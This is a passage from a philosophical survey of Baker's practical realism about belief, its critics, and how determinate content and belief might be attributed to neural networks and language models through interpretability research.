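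The dispositions also mention wanting a beer, which is another attitude. This circularity defeated the behaviourists, but it doesn't defeat Baker, because she isn't trying to translate talk of belief into other terms. *Mind and metaphysics*, another chapter of her book, lists the objection that practical realism is not "naturalistic". Baker grants that it doesn't provide, or aim to provide, conditions for having an attitude that are free of intentional and semantic terms.

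Her explanations are informative, even though believing that there is beer in the refrigerator partly consists in being disposed to go there for beer. If the belief were only that disposition, citing it would seem like explaining that a pill causes sleep by its power to cause sleep. But the belief consists of many dispositions, so citing it also tells us what Clyde would say to a guest and what would surprise him. Dretske presses the further question of whether the explanation is causal.

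### Dretske on money and the inside of the head

The main debate over practical realism is in *Explaining Beliefs* (2001), edited by Meijers, which includes a statement by Baker, chapters by her critics and her replies. Dretske argues that she has mistaken a fact about what gives beliefs their content for a fact about where beliefs are. A five-dollar bill has its value because of laws and institutions outside its owner's pocket, but the bill is in the pocket. In the same way, a state in the head may have content that depends on surroundings and history, as Dretske's own theory of content holds.

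Baker answers that asking where a belief is presupposes something false. Believing is a relational property of the person, so if the belief must have a location, it is wherever the person is. Dretske's comparison shows that inner beliefs could have broad content, but not that there are any inner beliefs. According to Gall, Baker agrees that the Standard View can allow for broad content. We can pick out a five-dollar bill as a piece of paper before we know anything about money. Baker demands a similarly independent way to pick out Clyde's belief, and Dretske still has to provide one.

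Dretske argues that a belief must be a state inside the person if it is to help determine where that person's body goes. Being an uncle, like having a belief, is a relational property, but it doesn't move the uncle's body, so we have no reason to look for it inside him.

However, placing the belief inside Clyde is not enough for its *content* to explain where he goes. Dretske admits that many defenders of the Standard View treat mental states like coins in a vending machine. A dollar coin gets its owner a ginger ale because of its physical properties, and the machine would respond in the same way to a perfect but worthless forgery. If beliefs work like this, what they are about has no effect on what people do. Some materialists accept that result, but Dretske agrees with Baker that content is relevant to what people do. He therefore needs to explain how a belief's relations to things outside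 a person make a difference to what happens inside.

Baker rejects the demand for location. She holds that causes are whatever successful causal explanations cite, with no metaphysical constraints on what they can be. Clyde's body must move for him to reach the refrigerator, and neural activity must move it, but none of this would have happened if he had not believed there was beer there. That is all she means by saying that a belief controls behaviour. Figdor thinks a view like this might dissolve the problem of how content can have effects. But then we can't appeal to a theory of causation to decide whether an explanation that seems successful is really causal. Astrologers also cite causes, and Baker has to rule them out by showing that their explanations fail, because she can't object that planets are the wrong sort of cause.

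### Whether the explanations move in a circle

Dretske's second complaint is about what is left for beliefs to explain. Baker admits that the brain moves the body, so someone could in principle find out where Clyde will be at three o'clock tomorrow by looking at his brain. Baker replies that when we view behaviour in terms of attitudes, we can see patterns that neuroscientists can't see from their point of view. Dretske objects that she gives no examples. He suspects a "tight little circle", in which we describe behaviour in a way that calls for attitudes and then introduce attitudes to explain behaviour described that way.

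Baker replies that people have explained one another in terms of attitudes from the start, whereas physicists introduced electrons to account for data they had already collected. Baker adds that we can describe many of the patterns without mentioning attitudes, for example by attributing character traits.

The example of character traits does not help her much, since it is hard to say what makes people generous without saying what they want for others. A better example would describe only where Clyde's body goes. If a chair blocks his way to the refrigerator, he walks around it, and if the kitchen door sticks, he uses the other one. These movements have different muscular causes, but they all end at the refrigerator. We can state this pattern without using the word "believes", and Clyde's belief that there is beer in the refrigerator, together with his desire for a beer, explains it. Dretske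 could accept the pattern and still say that a state inside Clyde produces it. The example would therefore remove the circularity without answering his first complaint.

Baker deliberately claims little about how the person is linked to the brain. Suppose a woman writes a cheque to a charity because she wants to raise her standing in the community. Baker accepts that certain neural activity has to occur for the woman to write the cheque, and that this activity would not have occurred without the desire, but denies that any distinct part of the neural process has to *be* the desire. The person's dispositions are coordinated with those of her brain, and Baker says nobody yet understands the mechanism.

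Baker defends this gap with an example from economics. A rise in the discount rate, the rate at which a central bank lends to commercial banks, can cause builders to start fewer houses. Economists explain the connection by what borrowers and builders expect and want, and nobody rejects the explanation for leaving out physics. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a physical mechanism in every causal explanation. But economists fill in the steps between the interest rate and the houses with the decisions of individual people, and Baker offers no comparable steps between the woman's desire and the movement of her hand.

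Gall thinks that leaving these steps to science puts practical realism at risk, because scientists might one day map attitudes onto brain states. She also doubts that any neural activity amounts to writing a cheque. The same movement of a pen can sign a cheque in one setting and a marriage register in another, so a description of the brain leaves out what makes the movement one action rather than the other. This supports Baker's claim that explaining why someone signed a cheque is not explaining why her hand moved, but the coordination between the two remains just as puzzling.

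### Antony, Elugardo and Beckermann

Baker answers Antony and Reinaldo Elugardo together on the brain-explain thesis and on whether metaphysics limits what can count as a causal explanation. She also answers both of them, and Dretske, on her main argument against the Standard View. With Antony she discusses a materialism that is neither emergent nor reductive. Antony's functionalism is an important test for Baker because it already grants that psychology is autonomous, so objections to reducing psychology to neuroscience don't apply to it. Baker needs an argument that no single inner state plays a belief's role against this version of the Standard View.

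Baker's reply to Ansgar Beckermann's chapter, "The Real Reason for the Standard View", concerns *microreduction*, the explanation of a whole by its parts and their arrangement. A critic could argue that Clyde consists entirely of physical parts, so either these parts, their arrangement and their surroundings explain why he would go to the refrigerator if he wanted a beer, or he has a basic disposition that they don't explain. The second option is emergentism, which physicalists reject. Baker can accept the first option without agreeing that Clyde's belief is a brain state, because the explanation may involve many systems in his body and much outside it. But she would then have to accept that some account of his parts explains why the right counterfactuals are true of him.

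Baker also responds to Albert Newen, who proposes an alternative to both practical realism and the Standard View, so the critics in the book do not all defend the same position.

### Physicalism as an extra premise

Von Eckardt and Poland try to rescue the argument from causal explanation without the restrictive idea of causal explanation that Baker attributes to her opponents. They distinguish two parts of her case. She first criticises the conception of explanation that she thinks supports the brain-explain thesis, and then argues that the thesis is false whether or not beliefs are brain states. They find neither attempt successful, and they replace the conception she attacks with physicalism itself. A simple argument of this kind might run:

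1. Beliefs causally explain behaviour.
2. Whatever causally explains behaviour is physical or realised in something physical.
3. So beliefs are physical or realised in something physical.
4. The physical states that produce behaviour in the relevant way are brain states.
5. So beliefs are, or are realised in, brain states.

An argument like this has the advantage that non-reductive physicalists already accept something close to its second premise. Baker could not dismiss it as a demand that all explanations be reductive. Von Eckardt and Poland also conclude that she could not use her criticisms of materialism against it, because these do not apply to physicalism as they understand it.

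This simple version of the argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Physicalism implies that something physical realises Clyde's belief, but not that his brain alone does. If what he believes depends partly on his surroundings, the physical facts that realise the belief include facts about those surroundings. A defender of the argument can say that the brain realises the *state* and the surroundings only help to give it content, as Dretske says of money. This again assumes that we can pick out the state before we know its content. Baker's opponents are right that physicalism gives her some reason to say what in the world makes her counterfactuals true, but they need a further premise to conclude that it is in the head.

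### Dispositions and stored representations

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, groups Baker with Gilbert Ryle and Eric Schwitzgebel, who also treat belief as a matter of what someone is disposed to do. Schwitzgebel compares believing something with having a personality trait. An extravert tends to enjoy parties, talk a lot and like meeting new people, but she needn't do all these things all the time. Someone who believes that there is beer in the refrigerator similarly fits, more or less closely, a pattern of acting, feeling and reasoning.

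Schwitzgebel's view therefore allows for cases in between belief and its absence. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* describes a person who sincerely says that women and men are intellectually equal but may be slower to credit women with academic brilliance. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say that this person fully believes what he says, and that it may be best to describe his state as indeterminate. Baker could say much the same, since some of the relevant counterfactuals would be true of this person and others false. Her view would then have to allow that there is sometimes no fact about whether someone believes that *p*, even when all the facts about what that person would do are settled.

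Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend stored representations against Schwitzgebel. On their theory, to believe something is to bear a certain relation to a structured representation, and psychologists discover what that relation is by studying how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed. Such a theory can explain why several dispositions change at once. When Clyde's brother telephones to say that he drank the last beer, Clyde immediately loses his dispositions to go to the refrigerator for beer, to send guests there, and to be surprised at finding only milk. If all these dispositions depended on one stored representation, the call could change them together by removing it. On a purely dispositional account, it seems a coincidence that they change together.

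A dispositionalist can reply that something in Clyde coordinates the changes, but that it needn't be a representation with the content "there is beer in the refrigerator". His brain might store a picture of the shelves, or a web of expectations about the kitchen with no separate part for beer. Schwitzgebel asks defenders of stored representations whether believing something requires a stored representation with exactly that content. If it does, their view depends on the mind having a particular design, and if it doesn't, they can no longer explain Clyde's trip by the activation of a representation with the exact content of his belief. Mandelbaum accepts that dependence and expects evidence for a language of thought to keep growing. So the dispute is partly empirical, and the telephone call shows only that the dispositions have some common basis.

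Curry suggests that both sides could be right about different things. He separates the beliefs people attribute to one another from the inner states that some cognitive scientists posit and also call beliefs. He compares this to the distinction between the colours we see and the ways surfaces reflect light. He argues that we should not identify these colours with ways of reflecting light, because surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different viewers. He thinks multiple realisability and broad content give us the same reason not to identify beliefs with brain states. If Curry is right, evidence of a stored representation would not by itself show what it is for Clyde to believe something.

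Baker could accept this division, but not Curry's view that there would be no believers without someone to attribute beliefs to them. As Gall explains, practical realism counts something as real if it is causally explanatory and doesn't depend on observers. Clyde would have gone to the refrigerator for a beer if he wanted one, whether or not anyone ever described him as believing anything. Baker also disagrees on this point with Schwitzgebel, who calls his own position a soft instrumentalism, on which attributing a belief is shorthand for a real but complicated pattern.

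### Whether practical realism is physicalism

Baker's *Saving Belief* is subtitled *A Critique of Physicalism*, and Janet Levin called her contribution to a 2020 book in Baker's honour "Saving Physicalism". Whether practical realism threatens physicalism depends on what physicalists must claim. If they must claim that content is reducible, Baker is not a physicalist. Melnyk is strongly inclined to think that physicalism, properly formulated, is reductive, but he admits that he has no conclusive argument for this.

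If physicalism requires only the dependence thesis, practical realism is compatible with it. Baker's *Practical Realism writ large* describes her wider metaphysics as compatible with various forms of materialism, and in 2009 she offered her own version of non-reductive materialism. Her example of duplicates who talk about jade does not count against this compatibility, because the duplicates' communities differ physically even though the duplicates themselves do not.

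Practical realism is compatible with non-reductive physicalism but does not support it. A dualist could agree that believing something consists in the truth of certain counterfactuals about a person, and add that an immaterial soul makes them true. The definition of practical realism allows this. A non-reductive physicalist who adopts the view therefore has to add a separate claim that the mental depends on the physical, as Davidson did when he added supervenience to anomalous monism.

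She then has to explain why the physical facts make the right counterfactuals true of Clyde. Facts about his body, his kitchen and the laws of physics provide part of the answer, because they can explain where his legs would take him in a wide range of circumstances. But the counterfactuals that constitute his belief describe him as *fetching a beer* or *telling* a guest where it is, and they apply only if he *wants* one or *understands* her question. Someone who knew only how his body would move would still need to know which movements count as these actions.

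## Determinate content in artificial systems

Computers have designers, who decide which voltages count as 0 and 1 and what the strings of digits stand for. No one designed Clyde's body, so no specification settles which of his movements count as telling a guest where the beer is.

### Codes that someone chose

Suppose a travel company keeps a list of cities on an ordinary computer, and one line records that Lyon is in France. Chip designers chose the voltages for 0 and 1, other engineers agreed on a string of digits for each letter, and the company's programmers decided that the second column gives a country. Each decision is an interpretation scheme. Given all three, the line has a definite syntax and meaning, and it would be false if the second column contained "Spain".

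Without the decisions, the physical state would leave much of this undetermined. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a bit string that decodes as either a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, depending on the scheme. The rest of the machine may determine which it is, if it sends the string to a screen rather than a loudspeaker. But the wiring doesn't determine whether the line in the list is about the real Lyon. A games company could store the same line on the same kind of computer as part of an invented world, where "Lyon" names no real city.

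A machine's symbols get their meaning from its designers' decisions, but deciding that a string stands for Lyon requires a thought about Lyon. A reductionist who wants to explain how any physical state comes to have content must therefore still explain how the designers' thoughts have it. A non-reductive physicalist can appeal to those thoughts without arguing in a circle, since she doesn't claim to explain them in other terms. But the meanings of the machine's symbols will be no more determinate than the designers' intentions. If nothing settled whether the designers meant plus or quus, their intentions would not settle which of the two their circuit was designed to compute.

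*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* suggests that a system's internal relations could reduce ambiguity without an outside interpreter. It argues from conscious experience that a brain state that amounts to seeing a red square can't equally well amount to seeing a green triangle. A rich set of relations would certainly exclude many interpretations. But in the five-state example, the internal relations fitted snow as well as rain, and the two Oscars share all their internal relations although only one thinks about H₂O.

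### Reading a network that nobody coded

An artificial neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit has an *activation*, a number that depends on the activations in the layer before it and on the strengths, or *weights*, of the connections between them. A language model is a large network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Engineers choose its layout and the code that turns words into numbers, but they don't choose the weights. These start out random, and a training program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions, so nobody decides which activations in the middle layers will stand for, say, the city of Lyon.

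People still fix the meaning of a system's inputs and outputs, since these are ordinary text. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take the content of a system's inputs and outputs for granted and ask how its intermediate states get their content.

Researchers often begin with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from a network's activations whether some proposition is true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their probe could predict from the activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. This shows only a correlation, which the network might not use. The researchers therefore changed the activations so that the probe would classify the tile on e4 as white,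 and the network made moves that suited a white tile better than a black one.

Chalmers connects probes with theories on which a state represents what it carries information about, such as Dretske's account of indication, and interventions with theories on which content depends on how the system uses the state. Geiger and colleagues require both, and add that the state must be able to misrepresent.

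An intervention is better evidence than a correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) ranks them this way and treats claims about counterfactuals as a further grade. But interventions also rely on assumptions. *Position* (2026) lists several that researchers have left unstated when they replace a network's activations, such as the assumption that the replacement doesn't activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant. If it does, the experiment shows how the network behaves when disturbed, which may not be how it normally works.

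It is also hard to show that a state can misrepresent. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that nearly always works like a simple algorithm for comparing two inputs, but one pair of inputs that differ puts it in the state it normally reaches for matching inputs. We would like to say that the state misrepresents this pair as the same, but an algorithm with an exception for the pair describes the network more accurately, and on that description the state is not an error. This is the disjunction problem in a new setting. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict more, or that the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and correct it. A reductionist would have to describe the correction without the word "error", perhaps as a change in the weights that makes such responses less common.

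### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these identify a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A system can do this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check whether either input is true while the other is false. The network had only two layers of three units between its inputs and its output, so the researchers could search it exhaustively.

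They looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units whose activations play the role of an algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by intervening on the units and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

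For example, suppose a unit's activation is the number of its inputs that are on: 0, 1 or 2. Like the electrical gate with three voltage levels, the unit is an OR gate if the middle value counts as "true" and an AND gate if it doesn't. Each choice affects how we can read the next layer, so the possible readings multiply. The total excludes readings that merely swap the labels 0 and 1.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the team increased the size of each middle layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but the researchers found no significant further drop beyond four gates.

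Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks differ greatly from large language models, in which nobody could list every circuit. But they also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of this variety is redundancy rather than indeterminacy, since a network may contain many circuits that would each be enough on their own. The different readings of a single circuit are closer to the rival schemes in Baker's argument, because they assign different gates to the same units with the same activations. In one respect they are more troubling than the schemes for the five-state system. Those schemes agreed about when each state was true, whereas here one reading may imply that a unit represents that *at least one* input is on, and another that *both* are. The researchers also had complete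 access to the network, so better instruments would not remove the disagreement.

### When any algorithm fits any network

In a trained network, one step of an algorithm rarely corresponds to one unit or a separate group of units. Researchers therefore translate a layer's activations into new variables before looking for the steps. A simple translation might rotate the axes along which we measure the activations. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of admissible translations, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm has to specify which translations are admissible.

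Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, if every reversible translation is admissible. The proof covers interventions that use only states the network can reach from some input, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
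- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Given the assumption about information, each layer is like the record of inputs that let a trivial machine count as testing for primes. Every input leaves the layer in a different state, so a complicated enough translation can assign each state the value the algorithm would have reached for that input.

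The experiments go further, because they include networks that cannot perform the task. Language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an intermediate step that records the order of the names. To test whether a model fit the algorithm, the researchers transferred the part of the model's state that supposedly encodes this step from one sentence to another, and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm.

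With complicated non-linear translations, the prediction was right 100% of the time, even for untrained models with random weights. With linear translations, such as rotations, the fit was nearly perfect only after full training. However, the non-linear translations did badly on names that the researchers hadn't used to find them. This is a good reason not to attribute the algorithm to a random network. Putnam's mapping for the rock had a similar weakness, because it matched only one run.

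Restricting translations to linear ones could therefore help a reductionist who wants a non-semantic fact to select a scheme. The restriction also has some physical motivation. Units in these networks begin by adding up weighted activations from the layer before, so the next layer can fairly easily use whatever a linear translation can extract from a layer. Geiger and colleagues report that, as of 2025, nobody had found an algorithm's variable in a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they admit that they can't formally justify their inclination towards the linear view.

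Even a justified restriction might not leave a single scheme. We can read one unit as either AND or OR by dividing its activations into two ranges at different points. Further interventions may narrow the choice, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which intervening on single components restores a unique answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique because they depend on a chosen level of abstraction. That kind of variety is harmless, since describing a network as computing XOR is consistent with describing it gate by gate, but the readings that Méloux and colleagues counted compete at the same level.

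The parallel with the brain is therefore close for inner symbols and their parts. It is weaker for the system as a whole, because the XOR network has the same inputs and outputs on every reading. Someone who attributes a belief to a whole language model, rather than to a particular pattern of activations, doesn't have to choose among such readings.

### Chalmers on logging a machine's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, a project he calls *propositional interpretability*. Researchers who find the concept of an earthquake in a system still need to know whether the system believes that an earthquake has happened or has one as its goal. His long-term aim is a *thought logger*, a program that would use facts about a system's algorithm, and perhaps its surroundings, to list the system's most important attitudes over time. The log for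 a chess program might record the goal of winning, a degree of belief of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have. He also says that his project of interpreting AI systems in terms of such attitudes doesn't require a language of thought, so a log of a system's attitudes could be accurate even if its inner states had no determinate grammar.

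Existing methods fall well short of this. Researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, and it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Another method uses a *sparse auto-encoder*, a network that re-describes a layer's activations with a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. One such unit responds to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening the corresponding activity made the language model Claude keep talking about the bridge. But just under half of these units seem interpretable, and the method is better at finding concepts than whole propositions. Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 with probes that detect which name a model has connected with which country, as in the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

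A complete thought logger would start from non-semantic facts and deliver contents. Whether that would amount to the reduction that non-reductive physicalists say doesn't exist depends on how the logger worked. To train a probe, researchers have to sort examples by whether a proposition is true, which relies on their own understanding of the proposition. In the work on the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude itself helped to interpret the units. A logger built in this way might be accurate without explaining what *makes* a state about a bridge, just as someone can recognise sarcasm without being able to define it.

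Chalmers describes another approach, in which the logger would apply a complete theory of the physical or computational conditions for having each attitude. That theory would be a reduction if it stated those conditions without semantic terms. He says we have nothing close to a complete theory, though he thinks partial ones are likely to be possible and that work on AI may help develop them.

### Recent evidence about belief in language models

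Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set inner states aside and ask whether a single degree of belief predicts what a model will do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to ask how likely something was and others to ask for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They inferred one number, *z*, between 0 and 1, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

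They had to restrict how *z* could relate to behaviour, because a single real number can encode any behaviour at all if the decoding is complicated enough. The same problem arises with unrestricted translations of a network's activations. For a choice between two actions, their main formula was

log-odds of choosing the action = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β greater than 0,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A higher degree of belief therefore always makes the action more likely, and α and β together fix the point at which the model is as likely to act as not.

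For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best of them, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers. Weaker models were less predictable, and often acted only at higher confidence when the prompt presented an equivalent decision as a bet.

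Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the view that predictive success is enough for belief, but still finds it hard to apply to language models, because their beliefs are unstable and depend far more on context than those of humans or animals. Models also readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

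One of Smolin and Wilder's own experiments gives this worry some support. They had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability after each round of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning it happened to produce. It may therefore be better to attribute some beliefs to a particular run of a model than to the trained model itself. This doesn't show that the models have no beliefs, since people also change their minds as they think.

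The philosophical case against attributing beliefs to language models is unsettled. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) considers two strategies for debunking the idea that these systems have minds and finds neither decisive, because both tend to beg the question. It also suggests that beliefs and desires may require less than conscious experience does. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) uses classifiers trained to detect models' beliefs to check whether the models are sincere when they deny being sentient. The classifiers indicated that the denials were sincere. This conclusion depends on whether the classifiers detect belief or only something that correlates with it, which is a general problem with probes.

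### A model that places Lyon in France

Suppose someone asks a language model which country Lyon is in, and it answers "France". We can compare what different accounts of content imply about this answer.

On a teleosemantic theory, training could give functions to the model's states, as natural selection does to a frog's. Some connections in the model have the weights they do because those weights helped it continue "Lyon is in" with "France". But their function might be to represent where Lyon is, or only which word is likely to come next. In the training texts, the two nearly always went together. If most of the texts had put Lyon in Spain, training would have favoured "Spain", which suggests that the state is about words. Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether the attitudes of language models are mainly about words or also about the world.

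Developers could train the model further by rewarding answers that people judge to be true. This supports the geographical reading, though the rewards would still depend on what people believe about Lyon. A teleosemanticist can reply that a teacher also relies on her own beliefs when she corrects a child's geography, and nobody concludes that the child has beliefs only about words. The reply is fair, but it assumes that we already have a theory of how the child's thoughts come to be about the city and not just her teacher's words.

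A network that by chance had exactly the same weights as a trained network would give the same answer without being trained. Classical teleosemantics implies that its states have no content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that Shea accepts a similar conclusion about Swampman, whose states would not have settled content when he was first created.

Someone who identifies belief with the dispositions of the whole system would also check whether the model gives the same answer in other languages, plans a trip to Lyon accordingly, and objects if a user puts the city in Spain. An experiment that Chalmers discusses shows that a model can have some dispositions of this kind and lack others. In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when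 given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. On a view like Schwitzgebel's, this looks like a case in between believing and not believing.

If the model has nearly all the dispositions relevant to believing that Lyon is in France, the dispositional view gives us good reason to say that it believes this, even if we haven't found a unique scheme for reading its activations. But we have described these dispositions as answering, planning and objecting, which are things that agents do.

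### Baker on machines and the first person

Practical realism also explains belief by what someone would do, say and think, so one might expect Baker to be sympathetic to beliefs in machines. Yet long before there were large language models, Baker argued that machines cannot act:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
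4. So machines cannot be agents.

Baker understands an intention as a state of endorsing a thought such as "I shall do A". The word "I" in this thought is not short for a name or a description. Oedipus, who killed Laius, can demand that someone find the killer without realising that he is demanding his own capture. Someone with a first-person perspective can also think of her thoughts as her own, not merely be aware of what they are about.

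The third premise is the most controversial. Baker defends it by arguing that programming consists of rules for transforming separate pieces of information, and that no amount of third-person information about oneself compels a shift to first-person knowledge. A computer might process a file that describes it in complete detail without ever thinking "that is *me*".

One objection is that machines aren't limited to what a programmer puts into them, because they can have sensors, learn from experience and even write their own programs. Nobody wrote down the rules by which the language model arrives at "France". Baker could reply that learning only gives a machine more third-person information. But the information that reaches a person's senses doesn't seem to compel the shift to a first-person perspective either, yet people have one. If everything mental depends wholly on the physical, some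 physical processes are enough for this perspective, and Baker needs a reason to think that no machine could contain them.

The reason might be that a first-person perspective isn't *computable*, meaning that no series of small, precise steps could produce it. This is compatible with physicalism, but nobody has shown it to be true or false. A language model's fluent use of "I" doesn't settle the question, because a system trained to continue human text would learn to use the word whether or not it had such a perspective.

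Even if Baker's argument succeeds, it concerns only action, not belief. The thought that Lyon is in France is not about oneself, and one could hold that a system believes it without being able to intend anything. But practical realism makes this view hard to defend. If the model cannot act, it does not tell anyone where Lyon is when it produces the word "France", and the counterfactuals about what it would do and say are not true of it in the ordinary sense. Someone who thinks the model has this belief must either reject Baker's third premise or give an account of belief that depends less on what the believer would intentionally do.
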